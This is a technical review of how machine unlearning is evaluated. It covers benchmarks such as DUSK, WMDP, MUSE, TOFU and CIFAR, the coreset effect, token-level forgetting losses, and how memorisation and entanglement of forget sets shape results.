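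The profiles form five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five, each time in a different style. The other 60 appear in only one document each, 12 per document, and that document contains all five versions of their profile. One document is the forget corpus and the other four are the retain corpus. Half of the 120 profiles in the forget corpus are therefore about professors whom the model should still know after unlearning. An ideal method would make the model forget only the 12 professors unique to the forget corpus and that document's wording.

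Seven measures check this.

| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | Whether the model can continue passages from the forget corpus word for word |
| Unique forget knowledge | Facts found only in the forget corpus |
| Shared knowledge | Facts found in both corpora |
| Unique retain knowledge | Facts found only in the retain corpus |
| Downstream capability | Average score on six general tests |
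| Privacy leakage | Whether an attacker can tell that the model was trained on the forget corpus |
| Retain deviation | Whether the same attack gives a different result on the retain corpus than it does for a retrained model |

In a 2025 preprint, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues report results for nine methods on Llama-3-8B. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget corpus and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. TAU first runs gradient ascent on the passages that the model has memorised best, then does a similar subtraction. The knowledge scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much wording a model's answers share with the correct answers.

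| | Unique forget facts | Shared facts | Unique retain facts | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient difference | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO with retain training | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
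| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

The two methods not in the table, gradient ascent and NPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model, scored 56.2 and 52.7 on the shared facts. All nine methods therefore erased much of what the retrained model knew, and none came close to forgetting the unique facts.

TAU did the most damage, removing about two thirds of the original model's score on both the unique forget facts and the shared facts. The other methods were somewhat more selective. Gradient ascent, for example, removed 71% of the score on the unique forget facts and 49% of the score on the shared facts. RMU and NPO kept the most shared facts, but they also forgot the least. On the privacy measure, where the retrained model scores 0 and the original model −100, RMU scored −98.6, so the model's training on the forget corpus was almost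 as easy to detect as before.

Most of this damage shows up only in the questions about the professors. The task-vector method showed no loss on the general score, at 40.3, and more than halved the score on the unique forget facts. Its ROUGE score for verbatim memorisation was 0.33, close to the retrained model's 0.35. A tester who saw only those three results would think the method fairly good and would not know that more than a third of the shared knowledge was gone.

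The ranking of the methods is less reliable than the general finding because the researchers stopped each run after the first pass in which its score on the unique retain facts fell below 70. The retrained model scores 84.8, so this rule guarantees that every method shows some damage. The rule was meant to make the methods comparable, but the score can fall far below 70 in a single pass, and the final scores range from 50.7 to 69.6. Adding retain training to NPO seems to have lowered its score on shared facts from 73.4 to 54.4, but that version ran for four passes instead of three and also forgot more. Comparing the methods at an equal level of forgetting would be fairer.

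DUSK is also an extreme case of overlap, because every shared fact appears in all four of the remaining documents. Real facts may appear far less often in the remaining documents, perhaps only once in passing, and then even a retrained model might not know them. The professors are invented and the model learned about them through fine-tuning, as in TOFU, so the scores may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining.

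Whether shared facts should survive depends on the request. Jeung and colleagues define unlearning as matching a model trained only on the retain corpus, so facts that also appear in that corpus should survive. This standard suits a newspaper that wants its articles removed, but it suits a person much less if they want a model to stop giving out their home address, which may well be on several websites. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous wants it gone however many documents contain it, so the retrained model's score of 98.3 on shared facts would be a failure.

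## How much of the forget set a method needs

Documents within a forget corpus can also share content, so a method may not need all of them. Pal and colleagues tested this by unlearning with small random samples of the usual forget corpora. They found that 5% of a corpus often gave about the same measured result as the whole. They call such a sample a "coreset", a term from research on training models with less data.

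### The coreset experiment

Pal and colleagues ran RMU and NPO on WMDP and MUSE. They drew five random samples of each size and averaged the results. Their forgetting score on WMDP is 100% minus the model's accuracy on the exam, so a model that only guesses gets the ideal score of 75%. These are the results for biology:

| Forget corpus | RMU: forgetting | RMU: MMLU | NPO: forgetting | NPO: MMLU |
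|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.4 | 58.5 | 35.4 | 58.5 |
| Full | 69.5 | 57.5 | 74.1 | 52.2 |
| Random 10% | 72.4 | 56.7 | 74.5 | 50.7 |
| Random 5% | 72.0 | 56.7 | 72.5 | 54.1 |

With RMU, a random 5% of the corpus produced slightly more forgetting than the whole corpus, and the MMLU score was less than a point lower. In cybersecurity, results with the 5% samples were within about a point of those with the full corpus for both RMU and NPO. RMU did well even with 1%, whereas NPO needed about 5%.

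WMDP supplies about 25,000 articles, but researchers usually use only the first 600 as the "full" corpus. A 5% sample is therefore 30 articles, and a 1% sample is six.

The results on MUSE are less consistent. On the Harry Potter books, RMU removed about as much with 5% of the corpus as with all of it, and with 5% it kept more of the knowledge it was meant to retain (54.6 against 40.3 on the retain questions). On news, the samples changed the results considerably. As in DUSK, the ideal privacy score is 0, and a score near −100 means the forget corpus is still easy to detect.

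| MUSE News | Wording | Forget questions | Privacy leakage | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| RMU, full corpus | 21.0 | 54.7 | 1.8 | 44.8 |
| RMU, random 5% | 20.2 | 13.0 | −16.4 | 40.9 |
| NPO, full corpus | 0.0 | 48.0 | 107.4 | 37.9 |
| NPO, random 10% | 20.5 | 42.3 | −99.6 | 38.5 |

RMU's average of 13.0 on the forget questions has a standard deviation of 17, so the outcome depended heavily on which articles were in the sample. After NPO with a 10% sample, the attacker could detect the forget corpus as easily as before unlearning. That model would not satisfy a request to remove particular articles, even though it copied no more wording than the retrained model.

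### Fewer articles, the same number of updates

A small sample works only if the method goes over it many times. RMU normally makes a single pass over the WMDP corpus, but with a 1% sample it needed more than 70 passes to match the full corpus. The settings that Pal and colleagues list for RMU on WMDP show what they held constant:

| Sample | Articles | Passes | Articles processed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
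| Full corpus | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| 10% | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| 5% | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 1% | 6 | 100 | 600 |

Counting repeats, NPO processed about 560 articles at every sample size, so the models received about the same amount of training. Replacing 570 articles with repeats of the other 30 made little difference to the scores. A small corpus reduces the work of collecting text but not the computation. A tester who shrank the corpus and still made only one pass over it would wrongly conclude that the method needs more data.

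*RapidUn* (2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the coreset effect. It varied the number of forget examples from 10 to 80, kept the retain corpus and the other training settings the same, and found that every method improved with more examples. If those settings included the number of passes, eight times as many examples also meant eight times as many updates, which could explain some of the improvement.

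On MUSE, Pal and colleagues did not always use the same number of updates for the sample as for the full corpus. NPO made five passes over the 10% news sample and ten over the full corpus, so it had about a twentieth as much training on the sample. That could explain its poor privacy result, but not RMU's worse privacy score with the 5% sample, because RMU had the same number of updates there.

### Choosing the sample carefully

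Pal and colleagues also tried three rules for selecting documents. The first took the documents that produced the largest gradients. The second grouped documents by their internal representations and took those at a moderate distance from each group's centre. The third took the documents that the model seemed to have memorised best. With 5% of the biology corpus, RMU scored 72.6, 73.8 and 69.5 under these rules, compared with 72.0 (standard deviation 1.8) for random samples.

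They conclude that elaborate rules offer only marginal gains, usually within the variation among random samples. But with NPO on 5% of the biology corpus, all three rules left MMLU between 55.7 and 56.6, while random samples averaged 54.1 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The choice of documents may therefore affect what a model keeps more than what it forgets, though each rule had only two trials.

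Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, found the same pattern with the number of updates fixed at 200. They hid Harry Potter questions in a large collection of general instructions, and biosecurity questions in a collection of medical ones. They then used three selection rules to find the target material from a few examples and pick a retain corpus. For any given unlearning method, the average forgetting score differed by at most 0.012 between rules. The scores for remaining ability differed much more, and were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.46 with gradient difference on a Llama model. Most of that difference may come from the retain corpora, since swapping only the forget corpora in a separate test with SimNPO lowered the score by just 0.02 to 0.03.

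A high forgetting score was probably too easy to get in this experiment. On one model, a selection rule called RASLIK found only 14 of the 90 hidden Harry Potter questions, so roughly three quarters of its forget corpus was unrelated material. Yet its average forgetting scores were between 0.96 and 0.99. A few relevant examples may have been enough, as the coreset effect would suggest, but the score also rises when a model can no longer answer anything. After unlearning with gradient difference on the data RASLIK selected, that model's remaining ability was only 0.105 out of 1.

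### Unlearning from keywords alone

To find out what in a small sample causes the forgetting, Pal and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, mark every keyword related to chemistry, biology or disease. They then ran RMU on only the keywords, kept in order. This produced most, but not all, of the forgetting that whole articles did. A random 5% of the articles contained about 14% of the corpus's keywords, because common terms recur across articles.

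The damage was similar too. Given the start of a passage about bacteria in urine samples, the model produced gibberish whether it had unlearned from the full corpus, 5% of it, or keywords. The passage came from the forget corpus but was about ordinary medicine.

Keyword lists do not contain statements such as "this gene makes the virus spread faster", so the model can't have been unlearning facts one by one. However, RMU made 300 passes over the lists, three times as many as over any sample of whole articles. Running it for as many passes over the remaining words would show whether the keywords themselves matter or whether any biology text would work as well.

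### Why a small sample is enough

Pal and colleagues suspect that the forget corpora are redundant, and they expect that the effect would shrink, perhaps a great deal, if the documents were independent. Repeated facts can't fully explain the result on WMDP, though. RMU came close to its usual score with six articles, which can't contain the answers to most of the 1,273 biology questions. The articles must share something broader than individual facts, such as their subject and vocabulary.

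The methods may therefore be responding to particular words. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that unlearning mainly disrupts a model's focus on the keywords that support the right answer, and that emphasising those words in the prompt recovers much of the knowledge. Dang and colleagues' trigger words, which disrupt a model's answers even to harmless questions, also fit this explanation.

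But a method can suppress other features more than keywords. In an experiment on questions about authors' names, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gave the unlearned model the opening words of the answer without the name, and the model then gave the correct name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly stopped it from starting the sentence. The two findings are compatible, because question-and-answer pairs repeat the same sentence patterns far more than research articles do, and a method may suppress whatever surface feature is most common in its forget corpus.

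Personal details provide a cleaner test, because one person's phone number can't be inferred from another's. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave unlearning methods between 5% and 100% of the private details found in emails from the energy company Enron. The models forgot details at similar rates whether or not the methods had been given them. The spread of forgetting between details correlated with the similarity of their gradients (0.73) but not with email links between the people involved (−0.04). Every question had the form "Tell me the [type of detail] of [person]", so the methods may have suppressed answers to that form of question. The retain questions were about news articles, so they would not reveal this.

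The forget questions may also be too coarse to show what a small sample missed. On a multiple-choice exam, a model that guesses counts as having fully forgotten, whether it has lost the facts or merely stopped handling biology text. Stricter tests do find differences between samples. When Chen and colleagues retrained unlearned models to recover the private details, models unlearned on a 10% sample chosen by gradient similarity resisted about as well as models unlearned on a random 50%.

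Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested whether a model could still infer a fact from related ones. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can work it out if it knows they have the same parents. With the forget corpus fixed at 236 examples and training at five passes, choosing such supporting facts for the corpus raised the score for this deeper forgetting by 0.033 to 0.167 across five methods, but also removed some nearby knowledge. Testing only the sibling relation would miss most of the benefit and make the choice of examples look unimportant.

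One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would build a forget corpus whose documents share vocabulary but no facts, unlearn a random 5% of it, and test the model on facts found only in the other 95%. If repeated facts cause the coreset effect, the model should still answer correctly. If the methods respond to vocabulary, the model should fail on these facts and on harmless facts expressed in the same words. If the usual questions are too coarse, the model should fail multiple-choice questions about these facts but produce them in open-ended answers or after a little retraining. More than one explanation may be right, and which ones are right could differ between RMU and NPO.

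### Durability after small-sample unlearning

By some measures, a model unlearned from a small sample closely resembles one unlearned from the full corpus. Pal and colleagues averaged the weights of two such models in various proportions, and the forgetting score stayed about the same throughout. An attack that adds adversarial text to the prompt lowered the biology score by 21.8 points for the full corpus and 20.7 points for the 5% samples.

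Pal and colleagues took models that had unlearned WMDP with NPO and trained them further on up to 600 examples of unrelated material, either grade-school mathematics or news classification. All the models recovered some hazardous knowledge. In some cases, most clearly when the biology models were trained on mathematics, those unlearned from small samples recovered more of it, and faster, than the others. In other cases the models were hard to tell apart.

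Pal and colleagues suggest that a large set of new fine-tuning examples can outweigh the effect of a small forget corpus. But the models unlearned with small and large forget corpora had received the same number of unlearning updates, so the difference may come from the variety of the forget corpus. The risk that fine-tuning will undo unlearning matters most for models that anyone can download.

### Forgetting only some of the words

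If a few words matter most for unlearning, a method could apply the forget loss only to those words. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) divides each forget example into unwanted words and general words and unlearns only the unwanted ones. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) finds the relevant words with two helper models, one trained on all the data and one on the retain corpus only. Where the two models' predictions for a token differ by more than a threshold, the method unlearns that token and the two on either side of it.

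On MUSE News, Wan and colleagues' method preserved other knowledge only slightly better than gradient difference did, although they report remarkably better preservation. Both methods removed nearly all the target knowledge, and the retain score fell from 0.55 in the original model to 0.20 with their method and 0.17 with gradient difference.

A better choice of words doesn't help much if the loss is poor. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, compared gradient ascent with a "saturated" loss on TOFU. For a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the saturated loss is

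$$\ell_f=p^{\beta}\log p$$

where $\beta$ is a setting. This loss reaches its minimum at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.14 for $\beta=0.5$, so training has no reason to push the probability any lower. Gradient ascent minimises $\log p$, which has no minimum, and keeps pushing. The quality score below is the percentage of target knowledge removed minus the percentage of retained knowledge lost. A language model judged the answers, including answers to reworded questions.

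| Words to forget | Loss | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated answer words | Gradient ascent | 39.5 |
| All words | Saturated | 41.5 |
| Annotated answer words | Saturated | 86.2 |
| Words chosen by a learned scorer | Gradient ascent | 27.2 |
| Words chosen by a learned scorer | Saturated, adjusted for the scorer | 78.1 |

The model did slightly worse with perfect labels and gradient ascent than with no labels and the saturated loss. Combining perfect labels with the saturated loss more than doubled the score. These are single runs, but the gap is large.

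*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to words at points where the model is uncertain what comes next, because such words tend to carry the content of an answer. A good TOFU score did not guarantee that the model had forgotten those words. On the 5% split, NPO had a forget quality of about 0.79, far above the usual threshold, but the model trained with it still gave the answer-carrying words an average probability of 0.53, compared with 0.38 for the retrained model. On WMDP, eight methods tuned to similar MMLU scores all scored between 36% and 41% on biology, so the test hardly distinguished between ways of choosing words.

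The two papers have conflicting results on whether uncertainty weighting or SatImp is better, even though both used TOFU's 10% split and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Koh and colleagues found that their uncertainty weighting achieved a forget quality of about 0.32, while SatImp, which weights words by the model's confidence in them, got 0.001. Yüce and colleagues gave SatImp a quality score of 60.7 and uncertainty weighting 39.4. The papers used the same forget corpus but different questions, scoring and tuning. Tuning alone can matter a great deal. Yüce and colleagues found that RMU beat several newer methods on TOFU after an adequate search for settings.

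Methods given the same forget corpus may still unlearn different material from it. One may train on every word while another trains on a tenth of them. If a new method combines its own word selection with a new loss and beats gradient ascent, the result doesn't show which part helped. Testers can find out by running each selection rule with each loss, as Yüce and colleagues did for part of their comparison.

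Which method looks better can also depend on the size of the corpus. On the full biology corpus, NPO forgot more than RMU (74.1 to 69.5) but damaged general knowledge more. With 5% samples the two were level, and with 1% samples RMU was more effective. A company that has found only six relevant documents would therefore learn little about which method to use from a comparison on 600.

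## Forget sets chosen at random and forget sets chosen to be hard

Much of the early evidence on how the choice of forget set affects unlearning comes from image classifiers. According to *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), testers commonly either draw the forget set at random from the training data or take every example of one class. Most training examples have little effect on a model, so a random forget set consists mostly of examples that hardly need unlearning, even though random selection prevents the tester from favouring easy ones.

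These experiments use the same images for both the forget corpus and the forget questions. The unlearning method trains on the images, and the tester then checks how many the model still classifies correctly.

### Why doing nothing can score well

Suppose a company trained a classifier on 45,000 photographs, including an ordinary side view of a horse and a blurred horse seen from above. Without the side view, the model would still have recognised the horse in it, because it learned from many similar photographs. But the model may get the blurred horse right only because it memorised that photograph and its label.

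Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measure this difference with a memorization score taken from earlier work:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the image, $y_i$ is its label, and $A(D)$ is the distribution of models that training on the dataset $D$ produces. The second term uses the same dataset without the image. If models classify the side view correctly 99% of the time when it is in the training data and 98% of the time when it isn't, its score is 0.01. If those rates are 95% and 15% for the blurred horse, its score is 0.80.

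Images in a random forget set are, on average, like those in the test set, so a model retrained without them should do about equally well on both. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed a random tenth of the training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained the model. The retrained model classified 94.7% of the removed images correctly, compared with 94.4% of the test images. Before any unlearning, an original model that gets all its training images right is therefore only about five percentage points more accurate on the forget set than the retrained model.

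Zhao and colleagues combine forgetting and retention in a "tug-of-war" score:

$$\mathrm{ToW}=(1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}})$$

Each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on one group of images. A perfect match scores 1, and forgetting too much costs as much as forgetting too little. Here is an example with invented accuracies:

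| | Forget images | Retain images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 70% | 99% | 90% |
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Unlearned model | 80% | 97% | 88% |

The unlearned model scores 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.86. Doing nothing scores 0.70 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.69, so the method is an improvement.

Leaving the model unchanged would score about 0.95 on Fan and colleagues' random tenth, so a method has almost no room to improve. The problem is smaller when a model generalises less well. The CIFAR-10 model that Zhao and colleagues used had a test accuracy of 84%, so leaving it unchanged would score roughly 0.84 on a random forget set.

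### Forget sets sorted by memorization

Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by memorization score and made three forget sets of 3,000 images each: one with the lowest scores, one with scores closest to 0.5, and one with the highest scores. They tested eight methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Fine-tuning, the simplest method, trains the model further on the retain set. Relabelling methods train the model to give wrong labels to the forget images. Random labelling updates the whole network, while SalUn updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set. The table shows tug-of-war scores.

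| | CIFAR-10: low | Medium | High | CIFAR-100: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| SCRUB | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Random labelling | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

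Leaving the model unchanged scores almost perfectly when the forget set contains the least memorised images, but very poorly when it contains the most memorised ones. The choice of forget set also changes the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10, where SalUn comes seventh of the eight methods on the least memorised images and first on the most memorised.

The accuracies behind the scores explain why. On the least memorised images, the retrained model was right 99.7% of the time and SalUn only 81.3%, so SalUn over-forgot. On the most memorised images, the retrained model was right only 23.4% of the time. SalUn was fairly close at 32.3%, while SCRUB was further away at 44.2%. SalUn's aggressive relabelling happened to suit images that the model could not have recognised without memorising them.

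This reversal did not recur on CIFAR-100, where SalUn got much worse as memorisation rose and gradient difference was best at every level. After unlearning with SalUn, the model still classified 33.6% of the most memorised images correctly, compared with 2.6% for the retrained model, and its test accuracy was 11 points lower. The finding that memorised images are harder to unlearn is much better supported than any rule about which method works best on them. Zhao and colleagues also tuned each method for the best tug-of-war score on each forget set, which a company without a retrained model could not do.

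They then tried choosing a method for each level of memorisation. They took a CIFAR-10 forget set with equal numbers of images from the three levels, left the least memorised third alone, used fine-tuning on the middle third and used SalUn on the most memorised third. This scored 0.97, while the best of four methods applied to the whole set scored 0.85. Splitting the set at random instead usually made the results worse, so the gain did not come merely from working in smaller steps.

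### Forget sets sorted by entanglement

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether unlearning is harder when a model represents forget and retain images in similar ways. Their entanglement score is

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}(\phi_i-\mu_R)^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}(\phi_j-\mu_S)^2}{\frac12\left((\mu_R-\mu)^2+(\mu_S-\mu)^2\right)}$$

where $S$ is the forget set, $R$ is the retain set and $\phi_i$ is the original model's internal representation of image $i$. The averages of these representations are $\mu_S$, $\mu_R$ and, for all training images together, $\mu$. The score is high when each set is widely spread and their centres lie close together.

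The three levels come from ranking images by distance from the overall centre. The 3,000 farthest images formed the low-entanglement set, and images nearer the centre formed the medium and high sets. On CIFAR-10, the low, medium and high sets had average scores of 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

Every method did worse on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement one, but by very different amounts. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB's tug-of-war score fell from 0.94 to 0.92, while SalUn's fell from 0.78 to 0.62 and random labelling's from 0.77 to 0.44. Zhao and colleagues suggest that teaching a model a wrong label for one image also spreads that label to similar images in the retain set. On CIFAR-100, though, SalUn's score fell by 0.16, the same as gradient difference's.

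Entanglement may not be the whole cause, because the more entangled CIFAR-10 sets also had higher average memorization scores (0.08, 0.13 and 0.39). Across these sets, the score for doing nothing fell from 0.94 to 0.76. Zhao and colleagues argue that the two properties are distinct, because all the sets they had chosen by memorization were highly entangled. The most memorized of those sets was the least entangled, so entanglement can't explain why it was hardest. But memorization could still explain the entanglement results.

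The score is also awkward for judging random sets. The centre of a random sample lies very close to the centre of all the data, which makes the denominator tiny. For 3,000 images out of 45,000, the score is about 13,000, so a random forget set would be rated far more entangled than the set labelled "high". Random sets are easy to unlearn because few of their images are memorised, even though they are mixed with the retain set.

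### Worst-case forget sets

Fan and colleagues searched for the hardest forget set directly. Let $w_i$ be 1 if image $i$ is in the forget set and 0 if it isn't. An outer problem picks the images, and an inner problem unlearns them:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w);z_i)+\gamma\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\theta_u(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i\big[(1-w_i)\,\ell(\theta;z_i)-w_i\,\ell(\theta;z_i)\big]$$

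Here $z_i$ is an image with its label, $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, and $\gamma$ is a small constant that stabilises the search. The size of the forget set is fixed. The inner problem raises the loss on the chosen images and keeps it low on the others. The outer problem then selects images whose loss stayed low anyway. Fan and colleagues alternated between the two problems for 20 rounds and let $w_i$ vary between 0 and 1 during the search.

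When the search chose a tenth of CIFAR-10, a model retrained without those images still classified all of them correctly, compared with 94.7% for a random tenth. The chosen images resemble those that Zhao and colleagues found easiest, so the two papers use "hard" in nearly opposite senses. Fan and colleagues call a forget set hard if the model keeps classifying it correctly, whereas Zhao and colleagues call it hard if it is difficult to make an unlearned model match the retrained one.

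*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the difficulty of unlearning depends both on which data must be removed and on how the tester judges success.

Fan and colleagues also compared nine methods with retraining. The table shows the average gap from the retrained model, in percentage points, over four measures: accuracy on forget, retain and test images, and the share of forget images that an attack classified as absent from training.

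| | Random forget set | Worst-case forget set |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1.9 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Further training of the last layers only | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Random labelling | 4.4 | 24.9 |
| SCRUB | 9.9 | 0.8 |

SalUn was closest to retraining on random sets but came sixth on the worst-case set. SCRUB moved from last to second, partly because its results varied widely between random sets. Further training of the last layers, which hardly changed the model, came first on the worst-case set.

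Most of SalUn's gap came from the attack, which classified 96% of the worst-case forget images as absent from training, compared with none for the retrained model. A higher percentage does not always mean better unlearning. The SalUn model still classified 99% of these images correctly, so relabelling had probably changed its confidence more than its predicted classes.

Worst-case forget sets resemble some real requests but are a poor model of others. Fan and colleagues found that a classifier trained without the worst-case set did about as well on test images as one trained on carefully selected data of the same size, so the images in the worst-case set were largely redundant. In a collection of celebrity portraits used to train a classifier to recognise blond hair, many of these images showed blond women, a common and easily learned combination. A newspaper article that repeats widely reported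 facts is redundant in a similar way. But a tester interested in requests to remove information that isn't redundant, such as a private person's unusual medical history, would learn more from highly memorised examples.

### What carries over to language models

These 2024 results come mostly from small image classifiers, and doing nothing does not have the same advantage in every test of language models. In TOFU, facts about one invented author don't reveal another author's birthplace, so a model must memorize nearly every answer. The original model therefore differs greatly from the retrained one, whichever authors the tester picks for the forget set.

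The choice of authors can still affect a comparison. *OFMU* (2025) tested six methods on five random TOFU forget sets, each containing 5% of the authors. Average forget quality was 0.38 for NPO and 0.33 for gradient difference, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.06, and their order could reverse between draws. OFMU's method led with 0.41, but SimNPO was only 0.02 behind, less than either method's standard deviation. Each method was run once per forget set, so some of this variation may come from training rather than the choice of authors.

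Results vary more between random draws when the forget set is very small. *RULER* (2026) repeated its tests with five more random draws on ten datasets. For one of its measures, the standard deviation between draws reached 0.112 for forget sets of at most 12 examples, but was no higher than 0.015 for sets of 1,000 or more. This matters in practice because a single person's deletion request may well involve only a dozen records.

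*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses the pathways inside a language model to select easy and hard forget sets. With the same unlearning settings, the hard sets led to less forgetting and greater loss of other knowledge than the easy ones. A benchmark's default split therefore tests only one of many possible levels of difficulty.

It is less clear which property makes text hard to unlearn. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, report that examples more entangled with the retained data also tended to be more memorised. If so, the effects of entanglement and memorisation will be hard to separate by comparing forget sets in language models as well. They also point out that computing memorisation scores requires repeated retraining, which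 is impractical for large models.

### Changing the model while keeping the data

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) changed only how entangled the knowledge was in the model. They kept the unlearning methods and the data, including the forget set, the same.

One experiment used six language models, each with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles were the forget corpus, and the retain corpus covered subjects such as history, geography and culture. A small part of each layer was reserved for biology. In a special form of training, biology articles changed only the reserved parts, while a tenth of the other articles passed through the network with those parts switched off. The six models used this training for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their steps. Three measures, including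 the entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues, confirmed that more of this training separated biology further from the other subjects.

Wybitul and colleagues then compared how much each model's prediction loss on retained articles had risen by the time its loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the rise on retained articles was about four times as large in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, it was only 1.3 times as large, and the error ranges overlapped. RMU raised the loss on retained articles very little in any of the models, so its fourfold difference was small in absolute terms.

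This is the best evidence so far that entanglement itself causes collateral damage, because neither the text nor the method can explain the differences. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models. For example, it may have changed where the knowledge is stored, since the technique was designed to concentrate biology in one part of the network. Larger models could also behave differently.

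This result means that difficulty depends on the model as well as the forget and retain sets. A method could do little damage to one model and much more to another, even with the same articles and test, because the two models learned the material differently.

### Damage to the nearest classes

Wybitul and colleagues also measured damage in medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were in neither corpus. The less entangled models again did better with two of the methods, though the results for RMU were unclear. An average over everything retained can hide a severe loss in neighbouring subjects, as the MMLU average did with virology.

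In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show how severe it can be. They grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader categories and made a classifier forget aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish formed the "adjacent" retain set, and the remaining 95 classes formed the "remote" one. The table gives accuracy on the training images. The last column averages accuracy over all 99 retained classes and is calculated from the two columns before it.

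| | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Remote classes | All retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Munba | 33.8 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| SalUn | 3.2 | 52.3 | 86.4 | 85.0 |
| GDR | 4.9 | 31.9 | 96.1 | 93.5 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 3.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0.0 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The DELETE model lost almost all ability to recognise fish, while the Munba model still recognised 92% of the other fish. Yet DELETE seems better on average at both forgetting and retaining. Its loss on the other fish barely affects the average because those four classes make up only 4% of the retained images.

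The goal of the experiment probably made the damage worse. Cheng and colleagues wanted accuracy on aquarium fish to be as low as possible. But a retrained model would have learned from four other kinds of fish and would probably still classify many aquarium fish as fish. To reach zero accuracy, a model has to classify all of them as something else, which is bound to affect how it classifies similar animals. Cheng and colleagues' own method avoided most of the damage, but its second stage trains specifically on the adjacent images, so somebody has to identify them first.

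Cheng and colleagues ran a test on text in which the adjacent examples were other sentences about LGBTQ people. They trained a classifier on data that wrongly labelled toxic sentences about this group as normal, then used unlearning to correct the error. After unlearning with SalUn, the classifier flagged 39% of the harmless sentences about LGBTQ people as toxic, up from 2%. Its accuracy on the remaining sentences fell much less, from 92% to 85%.

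### People with rare details

An average can also hide differences within the forget set. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied Enron emails that contain phone numbers. Houston's area code appears 135,307 times in the data and the rarest code appears once, so a random forget set will contain few or no emails with rare codes. In this paper, a "minority" is any group with an uncommon value, such as a rare area code or email domain, and need not be demographic.

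The experiment used three forget sets of equal size. The first was a random sample of emails. The second contained the same emails with every area code changed to the rarest one, so any difference in leakage between these two sets had to come from the code. The third contained real emails with the rarest codes. The table shows privacy leakage in GPT-2, a small language model, under an attack that uses the model's loss to guess which emails were in the training data. Zero is ideal, and a positive score means traces of the forget set remain.

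| | Random emails | Same emails with a rare code | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
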